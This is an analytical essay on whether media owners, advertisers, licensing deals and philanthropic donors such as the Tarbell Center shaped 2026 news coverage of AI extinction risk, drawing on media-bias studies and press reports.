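Some of the clearest evidence of owners' power comes from coverage of the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which loosened restrictions on the ownership of television stations. In *Corporate ownership and news bias*, Gilens and Hertzman (2000) compared newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain financially from this change with newspapers whose parent companies didn't. Coverage differed substantially between the two groups, and was more favourable in the newspapers whose parent companies stood to gain.

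The same law gave existing broadcasters free use of extra airwaves, which the federal regulator valued at between $11 billion and $70 billion. *Does Media Ownership Affect Media Stands* (Snider and Page, 2003; first presented in 1997) examined newspaper editorials about this gift. It divided the newspapers by whether their owners got more or less than 20 percent of their revenue from television. Every newspaper below the cutoff that took a position opposed the gift, and every newspaper above it was in favour.

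Snider and Page acknowledge that the perfect split depends partly on their choice of cutoff, and the pattern in the editorials weakens if the cutoff is 10 percent. The papers with little television revenue also included disproportionately many famous ones, such as the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, whose editors may guard their independence more carefully. And since these were editorials, the result doesn't show whether news coverage followed the same pattern.

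Almost all of the editorials that Snider and Page found opposed the broadcasters, even though the industry had billions of dollars at stake and some newspapers had the same owners as broadcasters. The industry had more success on its own channels, where stations ran thousands of advertisements for their side, some of them presented by local news anchors. Television news carried very few stories on the subject, and Congress left the gift in place.

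This suggests that owners may find it easier to keep a story out of the news than to push one in. Few viewers will notice that their local station hasn't mentioned the allocation of airwaves. According to the elite control explanation of AI coverage, an elite got frightening stories onto the front pages of competing newspapers, which would require the harder kind of influence.

### When an outlet changes hands

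Newspapers with different owners also differ in their readers, staff and history, any of which might explain the differences in coverage. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing the same outlet before and after a sale.

In 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, which owns local television stations across the United States, bought several more. Martin and McCrain (2019), in *Local News and National Politics*, used transcripts of more than seven million news segments from over 700 stations to study how coverage changed at the stations Sinclair bought. They compared that change with the change at other stations in the same markets over the same months, so that a busy period in Washington would affect both groups equally.

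Coverage of national politics rose by about 25 percent at the stations Sinclair bought, which increased its share of programming by about three percentage points. Martin and McCrain estimate that coverage of local politics fell by roughly 10 percent, and the slant of the news moved significantly to the right.

Viewers don't seem to have wanted this. The stations lost viewers in areas that leaned Democratic and gained only slightly in areas that leaned Republican, according to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters. Sinclair may have accepted the loss because running one national story on many stations is cheaper than sending out local reporters. Cost explains the extra national news better than it explains the move to the right. The great majority of viewers kept watching, so Sinclair lost little by making the changes.

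Other conglomerates, however, changed local coverage in different directions when they bought stations, so Sinclair was not a typical buyer. According to a summary from Stanford's business school, an owner's market share had little to do with how it treated local news. A large owner can evidently change a station's coverage a good deal, but we can't predict the direction from the owner's size.

Archer and Clinton studied a more famous sale, Rupert Murdoch's purchase of the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2007. They coded every weekday front-page story and editorial in the *Journal* and the *New York Times* for 2007 and 2008, plus three months of 2004. Politics rose from 30 to 47 percent of the *Journal*'s front-page stories after the sale. At the *Times*, which had the same events to report, it rose from 60 to 67 percent. The *Journal*'s share also rose relative to those of *USA Today* and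 the *Washington Post*. The amount of politics in the *Journal*'s editorials did not change.

Archer and Clinton conclude that ownership clearly matters, but the 2008 presidential election makes the size of the effect uncertain. The gap between the two papers shrank from about 30 percentage points to just under 20 after the sale. But it was only about 21 points in the three months of 2004, another election year, when Murdoch didn't yet own the *Journal*. So some of the narrowing may be what happens at a business newspaper in any election year.

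Archer and Clinton also can't say why Murdoch would have wanted more politics. He may have liked political news himself, or believed it would sell more papers. The same problem will come up with AI, because an owner might run the same frightening stories either to attract readers or to frighten the public.

### Advertisers

The evidence on advertisers is weaker, since much of it is individual cases. Herman and Chomsky describe how WNET, a public television station, lost its funding from the conglomerate Gulf + Western in 1985 after it showed a documentary critical of multinational companies in poor countries. Gulf + Western's chief executive called the documentary "virulently anti-business", although station staff, expecting such a reaction, had already tried to soften it. In another case, NBC planned a documentary series on environmental problems at a time when many companies were advertising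 their concern for the environment. No one would sponsor the series, apparently because it suggested that corporations were partly to blame.

ZNetwork's *The Propaganda Model* cites a survey in which 40 percent of respondents admitted that advertisers had influenced a story. This gives some idea of how widespread the problem is, but not of how often it happens, because an editor who gave in once in a 30-year career and one who gives in every week would both answer yes.

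Herman and Chomsky argue that advertisers prefer light entertainment and avoid serious controversy because it spoils the "buying mood". Such advertisers would be unlikely to want a commercial next to a report that AI may soon kill everyone. But advertisers also pay for large audiences, and such a report might attract one.

### Readers compared with owners

The strongest evidence against the idea that owners decide what newspapers print comes from *What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010). Gentzkow and Shapiro picked out 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other in congressional speeches in 2005. For example, when talking about the same tax, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted these phrases in the news coverage of 433 daily newspapers, which together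 had 74 percent of American daily circulation. A newspaper that used "death tax" more often got a more Republican score.

A newspaper's slant tended to match the politics of the people who lived nearby. Readers' politics explained 22 percent of the variation in slant among newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity explained 4 percent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Papers with the same owner had somewhat similar slants, with a correlation of 0.29, but mainly because chains tend to own papers in the same region. The correlation fell to 0.09 after Gentzkow and Shapiro adjusted for the state and the local vote. Political donations by newspaper companies and their executives didn't predict slant either.

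Gentzkow and Shapiro checked whether newspapers had persuaded their readers rather than followed them. They used church attendance, which predicts how people vote but which a local newspaper is unlikely to change. Papers in more religious areas still leaned further to the right, as we would expect if editors follow their readers.

Newspapers have a good financial reason to match their slant to their readers' views. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that an average newspaper would lose about 18 percent of its circulation if it moved one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, although this figure is imprecise. The average newspaper's actual slant was close to the most profitable one.

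Defenders of the propaganda model can reply that this study measures differences *between* newspapers, so it would miss a bias that all owners share. If every owner in the country kept a subject out of the news, the papers would look the same and the measured effect of ownership would be zero. Herman and Chomsky expect this uniformity on questions where large companies have common interests. Evidence that newspapers maximise profit also fits their model, which includes the pursuit of profit in its ownership filter.

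Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that their index averages over many topics. They think an owner may still strongly influence coverage of a particular subject if the owner cares about it much more than readers do, and cite Gilens and Hertzman's work on the Telecommunications Act as an example. Baum and Zhukov's *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict* found that common ownership affects newspapers more in countries where the press is not free, while market pressure affects them more in countries where it is.

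The power premise is therefore partly true. Owners can change which subjects their outlets cover and with what slant, especially when they have a lot of money at stake and the audience isn't paying attention. This kind of control is less likely to work on coverage of human extinction, because readers care about threats to their lives. Owners also control only their own outlets. Elite control could explain similar warnings in competing newspapers in many countries only if most owners shared an interest in publishing them, or if one source supplied all the newspapers.

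### Is the propaganda model testable?

The propaganda model is hard to prove wrong. Herman and Chomsky accept that journalists have some freedom and that the media report inconvenient facts, but they hold that such reports stay "within bounds and at the margins". Supporters can therefore treat a newspaper's silence about a corporate scandal as evidence for the model, and may be able to dismiss an exposé of the same scandal as marginal. Unless they say in advance how much critical coverage would contradict the model, almost any newspaper will fit it.

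Critics have also complained that the model is too deterministic. Herman replied that all models are deterministic to some degree, and that critics should show where this one predicts badly or offer a better one. Herman also called it a first approximation that may not apply at all in some cases. The reply is only partly convincing. Comparing coverage of Popieluszko with coverage of the Latin American victims was a real test, since the amounts could have been equal. But Herman and Chomsky picked the comparisons themselves, and a theory is very difficult to refute if its defenders may set aside the cases where it fails.

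The media scholar Philip Schlesinger pointed out that the model gives no weights to the five filters. As a result, it can't predict what happens when they conflict, such as when a powerful source wants a story in the paper and a powerful advertiser wants it out.

Other critics thought Herman and Chomsky had neglected disagreement among elites. Many Americans opposed President Reagan's policy in Central America during the 1980s, and the historian Walter LaFeber and the communications professor Daniel Hallin both saw this as a problem for the model. Herman answered that the model describes how the media behave and doesn't claim that they succeed in persuading people. Politicians had also disagreed about tactics, which left room for debate in the press, though seldom about whether the United States had any right to intervene. Hallin's research found that television's framing of the wars followed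 the debate among elites in Washington, a pattern close to what other scholars call indexing.

Herman wrote that the media serve elites without compromise when those elites are united and really concerned, and are more open when elites disagree. Technology executives and politicians often disagree about AI in public, so his model predicts a fairly open debate. People would expect that even without the model, which limits how much it can help explain AI coverage.

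Hallin also argued that Herman and Chomsky underrated journalists' professional standards. Herman thought those standards were part of the problem, because they teach reporters to treat official statements as a safe and cheap source of facts. A reporter who follows them may report a famous AI researcher's warning respectfully, but would do the same with a chief executive's reassurance.

### What the model predicts for AI

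Herman's account of the chemical industry is probably the nearest precedent. Companies could sell new chemicals without independent proof that they were safe, and the agency that regulated them was underfunded. Journalists nevertheless used the phrase "junk science" for research by environmentalists and by lawyers suing the industry, not for research the industry had funded. Herman believed reporters had picked up this usage from the companies.

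By analogy, if media owners and big advertisers profit from AI, as many of them hope to, the propaganda model predicts reassuring coverage. Newspapers would be enthusiastic about new products, treat people who warn of catastrophe as cranks, and pay little attention to harms that might lead to lawsuits or expensive regulation. The largely positive tone of AI news up to 2025 fits this prediction quite well, but a week of front pages about human extinction does not.

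A supporter of the model could say that AI companies are now important sources, and that journalists report extinction warnings because people at those companies issue them. The sourcing filter would then have to outweigh the advertising and ownership filters, which is consistent with the model but not something it predicts. This explanation also attributes power over coverage to news sources instead of owners.

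Another possible defence is that extinction warnings are reassuring, because they make the product sound impressive and distract people from what it is already doing. If so, extinction should get more coverage than harms that cost AI companies money. But in the 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues, which runs to October 2024, legal and rights problems came up more than four times as often as existential risk. The strategy may have changed since then.

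Even if owners had far more power than these studies found, they would not necessarily use it to spread fear. People who expect to make money from AI have a reason to calm the public. The elite control explanation therefore depends on the motive premise, which is that some group with influence over the news gains more from fear of AI than it loses.

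## Do the owners of news outlets want AI to be feared?

Several owners of large American news outlets have billions of dollars invested in AI and could lose money if the public or the government turned against it. Their public statements about AI are mostly hopeful. Publishers without such investments have more mixed interests, because many sell articles to AI companies while also accusing AI companies of copying their work and taking their readers.

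### What the owners have in AI and say about it

| Outlet | Owner | Interest in AI |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* | Jeff Bezos | largest shareholder in Amazon; joint head of the AI company Project Prometheus |
| *TIME* | Marc and Lynne Benioff | Marc Benioff runs Salesforce, which has invested in Anthropic |
| CBS News and CNN | Skydance, led by David Ellison | Ellison's father co-founded Oracle, which rents out computing power for AI |
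| X | Elon Musk | also controls the developer of the Grok chatbot |
| TBPN, a talk show about technology | OpenAI | develops ChatGPT |

Bezos owns around 8 percent of Amazon, according to TechRadar's *'I think those people are dead wrong'*. Project Prometheus, which develops AI for engineering and manufacturing, launched with $6.2 billion, as Franco reports in *Jeff Bezos isn't worried about the AI bubble*. In a CNBC interview in May 2026, Bezos said that people who expect AI to ruin young workers' prospects were "dead wrong", and warned against regulating the technology too early. NDTV's *Amazon Founder Calls AI Pessimism Wrong, Blames "Smart" People* quotes him as saying the public is pessimistic because "a bunch of smart people" tell them to be. These remarks were mainly about jobs, so they don't show what Bezos thinks about extinction. But an owner who talks like this presumably doesn't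 want his newspaper to frighten people about AI.

Benioff's position is more complicated because his business software company, Salesforce, owns part of Anthropic. Salesforce first invested about $50 million in 2023. By the time Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing, the stake was worth roughly $5 billion, or two-thirds of Salesforce's strategic investments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's IPO filing means Salesforce's early AI bet is about to become*. Benioff thinks the listing could earn Salesforce "tens of billions", according to Asianet Newsable's *Marc Benioff Says Microsoft Shut Salesforce Out Of OpenAI*.

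Benioff has nevertheless warned about one kind of AI danger. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said that AI models had become "suicide coaches" and asked for regulation, according to Bizcommunity's *Salesforce CEO calls for AI regulation following "suicide coaches" deaths*. In September, about a week after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a reporter asked him about extinction. The question gave the owner of *TIME* an easy opportunity to promote the extinction warning, but he dismissed the idea. *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry* (Herrera, 2026) adds that he wanted AI companies to be liable for the harm they cause, as carmakers are, but declined to say whether governments should regulate them.

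When the Benioffs bought *TIME* in 2018, the seller announced that the couple would stay out of its journalistic decisions, according to TRT World's *Salesforce co-founder to buy Time magazine for $190 million*. *TIME* has since published at least one story that was awkward for Anthropic, revealing in February 2026 that the company was dropping its promise never to train a model without first guaranteeing that its safety measures were adequate, as Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* recounts. This is only weak evidence of independence, because Anthropic's chief science officer defended the decision in an interview with *TIME* for the story.

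David Ellison gained control of CNN on 6 October 2026, when Paramount, which already owned CBS News, finished buying Warner Bros. Discovery. PBS News' *After tumultuous fight, Paramount completes takeover of Warner Bros* (2026) describes the deal as a further concentration of power in an industry that a few companies already ran. To settle a lawsuit by 12 states, the new company has to set up a five-person board to handle disputes over bias and fairness at CNN and CBS News. According to Gulf News' *Hollywood reshaped*, critics doubt that the board will prevent interference, because the company's own directors will appoint its members. Ellison did not yet control CNN when it covered Coxon's resignation in September.

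Musk is the main exception among these owners, because he has spread extinction warnings despite having a lot of money in AI. He compared AI to a demon in 2014, signed the call for a pause in 2023, and now controls both a large platform and an AI developer. But he gave the first of these warnings eight years before he bought Twitter, so a plan to use the platform for profit can't explain why he started.

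The *Los Angeles Times* belongs to another billionaire, the medical entrepreneur Patrick Soon-Shiong. In 2026 it published both *How AI could put humanity at risk* and the column arguing that AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own. The two articles give little sign that he told the paper how to cover AI.

### Opinion and news at the *Washington Post*

The *Post* is the best test of whether coverage follows an owner's interest in AI, because Bezos has openly intervened in one part of the newspaper and mostly left the other alone.

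Bezos did intervene in the *Post*'s opinion section. In February 2025 he announced that it would promote "personal liberties and free markets" and leave opposing views for others to publish. The opinion editor, David Shipley, resigned after Bezos told him that any answer short of "hell yes" had to be a no. Shipley's replacement, Adam O'Neal, told the staff that being "reconciled" to the changes wasn't enough. Common Dreams' *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?*, an essay very hostile to Bezos, collects these quotations and contrasts them with his 2018 remark that he would be "humiliated to interfere" with the *Post*'s coverage.

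The section has since been enthusiastic about AI. Paul Farhi, who reported for the *Post* for 35 years, looked through six months of its commentary on data centres for Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026). He found no editorial or opinion column that opposed building them, although many Americans do. Other pieces attacked people who worry about AI. One was headlined "Why the AI Jobs Panic Is Misplaced", and another called Senator Bernie Sanders "the leading Luddite of the 2020s". After someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, an editorial warned that opposition to AI could turn into "an irrational frenzy".

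The opinion editors often didn't tell readers that Bezos had a financial interest in what they were recommending. OPB's *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure* (2025) gives two examples from the same week. One editorial supported a new generation of small nuclear reactors, and Amazon had bought a stake in a company that develops them to power Amazon's data centres. Three days later, another urged Washington to approve self-driving cars faster, less than three weeks after Amazon's self-driving car company, Zoox, had named the city as its next market. A *Post* spokesperson told Washingtonian that the paper aims to disclose the ownership in editorials that mention Amazon or Bezos "in a meaningful way". Bezos has written that he is "not an ideal owner" when it comes to the appearance of conflict, according to WBUR's article of the same title.

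None of these accounts reports that Bezos asked for an editorial about AI. His documented order was about ideology, and an opinion section committed to free markets would probably support data centres even if its owner had no shares in Amazon. This looks like the indirect control that Herman and Chomsky describe. We can't tell from the editorials how much of the enthusiasm comes from Bezos's politics and how much from his investments.

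The *Post*'s reporters have been much more sceptical. They have written about data centres' electricity and water use, and about noise and pollution for people nearby. On 7 June 2026 the front page carried a story about local opposition to an Amazon data centre in Ohio, with a note that Bezos owns the *Post*. Critics of the newspaper think its news coverage is biased too. Truthdig's *WaPo Goes to Bat for Data Centers* objects to a story headlined "There's a Reason Electricity Prices Are Rising. And It's Not Data Centers." But the story might be right about electricity prices, and one headline can't outweigh the critical reporting that Farhi describes.

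Mullin, Wemple and Robertson report in *How Jeff Bezos upended The Washington Post with layoffs and cuts* that Bezos hasn't visited the newsroom since 2023 and stays out of daily operations. But he decided to cut its budget in half, and in February 2026 the *Post* laid off about 350 of its 800 journalists. An owner can reduce critical coverage this way without discussing a story, because fewer reporters produce fewer investigations. The *Post* was, however, losing more than $100 million a year, which is a sufficient reason for cuts, and Bezos said he wanted to protect investigative journalism.

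So the danger message is weaker in the part of the *Post* where Bezos has used his power most than in the part he leaves alone. If he wanted people to fear AI, we would expect the reverse. This evidence is limited, because Farhi's search was one journalist's reading and had no coding rules. It was also about data centres, and the opinion section might treat extinction differently.

### An AI company buys a talk show

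In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily three-hour talk show for people who work in technology. Its two hosts interview technology executives in a friendly way and bang a giant gong when a company raises money. TheWrap's *The Media Front* repeats a *Financial Times* estimate that the price was in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. That is a lot for a show with about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. But its audience includes many founders, investors and executives, according to KIOS's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026).

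OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN's hosts would choose their own guests and make their own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, OpenAI put the show in its strategy department, under Chris Lehane, and said it would use the hosts' talent for marketing. Sam Altman wrote that he didn't expect them "to go any easier on us", as Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports. However, OpenAI decided to close the show's advertising business, worth $30 million, so the hosts now depend on OpenAI for money. They never did much investigative reporting that OpenAI would need to suppress, and they say they were "never in the scoop industry".

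The purchase is informative mainly because OpenAI chose a cheerful talk show, which would be of little use to a company trying to make the public afraid. According to Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026), the company had recognised that the story about AI had turned negative outside Silicon Valley, and wanted a bigger part in changing it. Still, Altman did sign the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, and OpenAI may gain from some warnings, for example when it talks to governments.

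### How licensing deals work

Most publishers don't own AI companies, but a growing number license their articles to them for payment. The AI company may train its models on the publisher's archive, use current articles in a chatbot's answers, or both. Under a 2025 agreement, for instance, OpenAI pays the *Washington Post* so that ChatGPT can show its articles and links when people ask about the news.

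OpenAI began signing licensing deals with news publishers after authors and publishers sued it in 2023, according to *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026). Its partners include the *Financial Times*, *The Atlantic*, *Le Monde*, the German group Axel Springer and *TIME*, whose owner's company has invested in OpenAI's main rival. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026, AI companies had about 280 licensing deals with owners of all kinds of copyrighted material.

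The parties to these deals often keep the terms secret. The best-known deal is OpenAI's with News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times* of London and the *New York Post*. It is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in cash and partly in credits, according to *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025). That is about $50 million a year, roughly half of what the *Washington Post* was losing.

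Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers (programs that copy web pages) to stay away. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) found that 484 sites removed their restrictions on OpenAI's crawler between August 2023 and October 2024. Many of these sites belonged to publishers that had announced deals with OpenAI. The deals changed what OpenAI could copy, but this is not evidence about what the publishers' reporters wrote.

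A publisher with such a contract has some reason to want the AI company to prosper and renew it. Individual reporters probably feel little pressure, because a fixed fee doesn't fall when the newspaper prints a critical article, and reporters usually get no share of it. *Le Monde* is unusual in giving journalists 25 percent of its AI revenue, which gives them a small personal stake in good relations with OpenAI.

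Publishers that need money can also end up promoting AI without a deal. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) found that much of the coverage repeated companies' product announcements, especially in specialist technology outlets. The study links this to outlets' efforts to find new revenue and draw readers from search engines, and to a shortage of journalists who know enough about AI to question the announcements.

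### Why publishers might dislike AI companies

Publishers also have two large complaints about AI companies. One is that the companies trained their models on articles without permission. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft over this in December 2023, and other publishers have brought similar cases.

The second complaint is about lost readers. As an invented example, suppose a local newspaper spends a month investigating an unsafe bridge, and 10,000 people then search for news about it. If 4,000 of them click on the article, the newspaper can show them advertisements and perhaps sell a few subscriptions. If the search engine puts an AI summary at the top of the page, and only 1,500 people click, the newspaper has lost more than 60 percent of its readers from search, but the investigation cost just as much. *Great Disappearance Acts* argues that small publishers suffer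 most, because they struggle both to earn money from their articles and to stop AI search systems from using them without permission.

A publisher with these complaints can still want cheap AI tools, even while it seeks licence fees and damages from AI companies. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) points out that several prominent media groups are suing AI companies while AI-generated text appears in American newspapers, including those owned by some of the largest chains.

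Still, the complaints could affect coverage, and they are the most plausible reason for a publisher to want hostile stories about AI. They mostly give publishers a reason to want stories about present harms related to copyright, unreliable summaries and the decline of journalism. A publisher in a copyright case wants people to see the AI company as a business that took something without paying, and has no obvious use for a report that AI may kill everyone by 2036.

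An angry publisher might welcome any story that damages an AI company, including one about extinction. If so, publishers that are suing AI companies should run more extinction stories than publishers that license articles to them. O'Connell saw headlines about the end of humanity in both the *New York Times*, which sued OpenAI, and the *Financial Times*, which licenses articles to OpenAI. Two newspapers are too few for a test, but this pair doesn't suggest that lawsuits explain the headlines.

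### Does coverage change after a deal?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether newspapers cover AI differently after signing a licensing deal, or whether newspapers with deals cover it differently from those without. The dates of many deals are public, so researchers could study this much as Martin and McCrain studied Sinclair's television stations.

They would need stories from the year before and the year after each deal, and stories from the same months in newspapers that hadn't signed. The people coding the stories shouldn't know which newspapers had deals. Here is how the results might look for stories about OpenAI, again with invented numbers:

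| Newspapers | Critical stories, year before | Critical stories, year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with OpenAI | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Did not sign | 42% | 30% | −12 points |

Criticism of OpenAI fell at the newspapers that signed deals with it, but it fell even further at the newspapers without deals, perhaps because OpenAI had a good year. Compared with them, the newspapers that signed became 7 points *more* critical, so the drop in the first row is not evidence that OpenAI bought kinder coverage.

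The comparison is harder because publishers choose whether to sign deals with OpenAI, and those that do may already have been friendlier to the company or more in need of money. Researchers could check whether coverage in the two groups was following the same trend before the deals. They could also compare a newspaper's stories about its partner with its stories about rival AI companies, since a general change in the newspaper's attitude to AI would affect both. They should count stories as well as measure their tone, in case editors drop critical ones. They should also code extinction warnings separately, because a newspaper could become gentler about OpenAI's products while reporting just as many of these warnings.

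Until someone does this, the *Post* remains the best evidence. It suggests that an owner's interests in AI make coverage more reassuring, at least on the opinion pages, which is the opposite of what the elite control explanation requires. Musk and Altman have both endorsed extinction warnings, but neither controls a newspaper or a television network. Bezos talks optimistically about AI, and Benioff dismissed the extinction warnings while they were in the headlines. Owners with money in AI may be keeping some criticism out of the news, but they either couldn't stop the extinction stories of September 2026 or didn't try.

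## Who pays for journalism and campaigns about AI risk, and does the money change the message?

The elite control explanation assumes that powerful people want the public to worry about AI. Some philanthropic donors fit that assumption better than media owners with money in AI, who mostly want the public to feel good about it. These donors openly say they want people to take AI's dangers more seriously, and they pay for journalism and online videos on the subject. AI companies and their investors also pay for journalism and political campaigns, usually with the opposite aim. We know roughly how much money is involved, but we know much less about whether it changes what people read.

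### The Tarbell Center

Most of the argument is about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit launched in 2022 that trains reporters to cover AI and pays for some of their work. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a public database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants to the centre totalling $25,993,457.

| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23,100,930 | 89% |
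| Jaan Tallinn | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 1% |
| Seven others | about $39,000 | under 1% |

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Tallinn made his money at Skype. Both are leading donors to the AI safety movement, which consists of researchers, donors and campaigners who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. This movement overlaps with effective altruism (the "EA" in the table), which seeks to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good.

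Tarbell's main programme is a one-year fellowship. Fellows take a 10-week course on AI and journalism, attend a week-long summit near San Francisco, and spend nine months in a newsroom. Stipends are $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior ones, according to Roush (2026) in *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants*. The newsroom therefore gets an extra reporter for little or no money. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*.

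*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by the news site Semafor, reports that *TIME* has had four Tarbell fellows and that Bloomberg, NBC News, The Verge and the *Los Angeles Times* have also taken part. People familiar with the arrangements at three of the host companies told Tani that fellows answer to the newsroom's editors, not to Tarbell. Semafor also had a fellow, but ended the agreement after a few weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

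Tarbell also gives reporters grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual projects, such as work that holds AI companies accountable or investigates how governments and militaries use AI (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*).

In October 2026 Tarbell began funding whole newsrooms, and it plans to give away at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The first two grants went to projects connected with NPR, the American public radio network. A team that covers power and influence gets $250,000, and *Machine Gods*, a new show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, gets $480,000. Tarbell's priorities for the rest include lobbying, AI policy, accidents, Chinese AI, the labour market and AI's "transformative potential". Extinction isn't listed separately, though it could easily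 come up under several of these subjects. The programme started too late to have caused the extinction headlines of September.

Tarbell's $10 million pledge is much larger than its earlier grants, which totaled about $400,000 over four years (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). The $400,000 presumably leaves out most of the fellowships, because 16 stipends at current rates cost at least $960,000 a year.

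Tarbell promises that recipients will make all their own editorial decisions. Its director, Cillian Crosson, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. The centre names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to tell readers about its support. According to Abu-Fadel, Roose said that Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had worked with Tarbell before without interference. Roose was not a neutral source, since his own show had just received $480,000.

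Tarbell also owns Transformer, a publication that covers AI for policymakers and gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* states its "core views" that AI may soon reshape society and could pose risks on the same scale. It also promises a range of opinions and says that funders don't choose or review stories. Even so, donors know what general outlook their money will pay for.

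### What readers were told

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that criticised it. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and one of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which helps fund Tarbell. According to Tani, OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC quietly added a note about the connection. The institute has supplied less than 1 percent of Tarbell's recorded income, so it is not an especially likely source of pressure. Still, readers have an obvious interest in knowing when one party to a dispute helps fund the salary of the reporter covering it.

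In August, *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), a Fox News article, reported that *TIME* and The Verge were not disclosing the funding. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, *TIME* ran a cover story on the industry's growing alarm, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). The conservative site Townhall wrote that two of the story's three reporters, Harry Booth and Billy Perrigo, were affiliated with Tarbell and that *TIME* had "reportedly" kept this from readers. Townhall also reprinted a social media post alleging that Tarbell funded both of them.

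Townhall offered no document or statement from either organisation to support this. Two weeks before the cover story, TIME (2026) announced in a memo that Booth, who joined in 2024, was becoming a staff writer, and listed Perrigo as one of its AI correspondents. The memo doesn't mention Tarbell. If Tarbell was paying either reporter in September, *TIME* should have told its readers. The case for disclosure is weaker if a fellowship had ended long before, although some readers would probably still want to know.

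Naina Bajekal, the communications director of Coefficient Giving, used to be *TIME*'s executive editor. She told Tani that Coefficient is not involved in coverage decisions. *TIME* has also accepted outside support for reporting on nuclear security, through a fellowship it announced with the nonprofit Outrider.

Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues for broader disclosure, in which reporters explain who is behind a warning about AI, what ideas shaped it and who pays for that person's work. For instance, a story about the Future of Life Institute's lobbying could mention the cryptocurrency donation of more than half a billion dollars that the institute received in 2021. This rule seems sensible, provided reporters also apply it to people who say AI is safe. A claim's funding is a reason to check it more carefully, but doesn't make it false.

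### Why critics call it influence

Critics argue that a donor can influence coverage without ever editing a story. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and the media, points out that Tarbell has already exercised influence by choosing the fellows. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a very hostile article, makes the same argument about the reporting grants, because choosing which proposals to fund affects which stories exist.

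Tarbell's recruitment supports this argument to some extent. *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, an advertisement aimed at effective altruists, calls journalism a neglected career among "those interested in reducing risks from advanced AI". It adds that journalists can lead the public debate and get people to engage with particular policies and safety standards. So Tarbell looked for at least some of its reporters among people who were already worried. Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Even judges who follow that standard will choose many worried reporters if many worried people apply.

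The critics also suspect a financial motive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving and Tallinn together supplied 97 percent of Tarbell's recorded income. These investors might gain if fear of AI led to rules that Anthropic could meet more easily than its rivals. That would be regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of it, shapes rules to its own advantage.

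This is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain well why the donors care about AI risk. By 2026, wealthy supporters of the AI safety movement had been funding work on extinction for about a decade, roughly twice as long as Anthropic had existed. Moskovitz also signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. He and Tallinn may believe what they say, and may have invested in Anthropic because its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals. Tarbell's fellows don't consistently protect Anthropic either. Tani found that some of their work was critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and some was positive about AI.

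OpenAI objected to the funding of the NBC story, not to its accuracy. Crosson replied that the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of answering its findings, and he has a point. But an accurate story can still be part of a slanted selection. A newspaper that accurately reported every plane crash and never mentioned a safe landing would give its readers a poor idea of the risks of flying.

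The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, looked for such a slant in the work of the 2025 fellows. AI safety and regulation were among the fellows' most frequent subjects, but they also wrote about chatbots that might encourage eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and the electricity that data centres use. The review had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether other AI reporters chose different subjects that year. Most of these examples are present harms or misuse, so they could show that the fellows' work was gloomy, but not that Tarbell's money led them to write extinction warnings.

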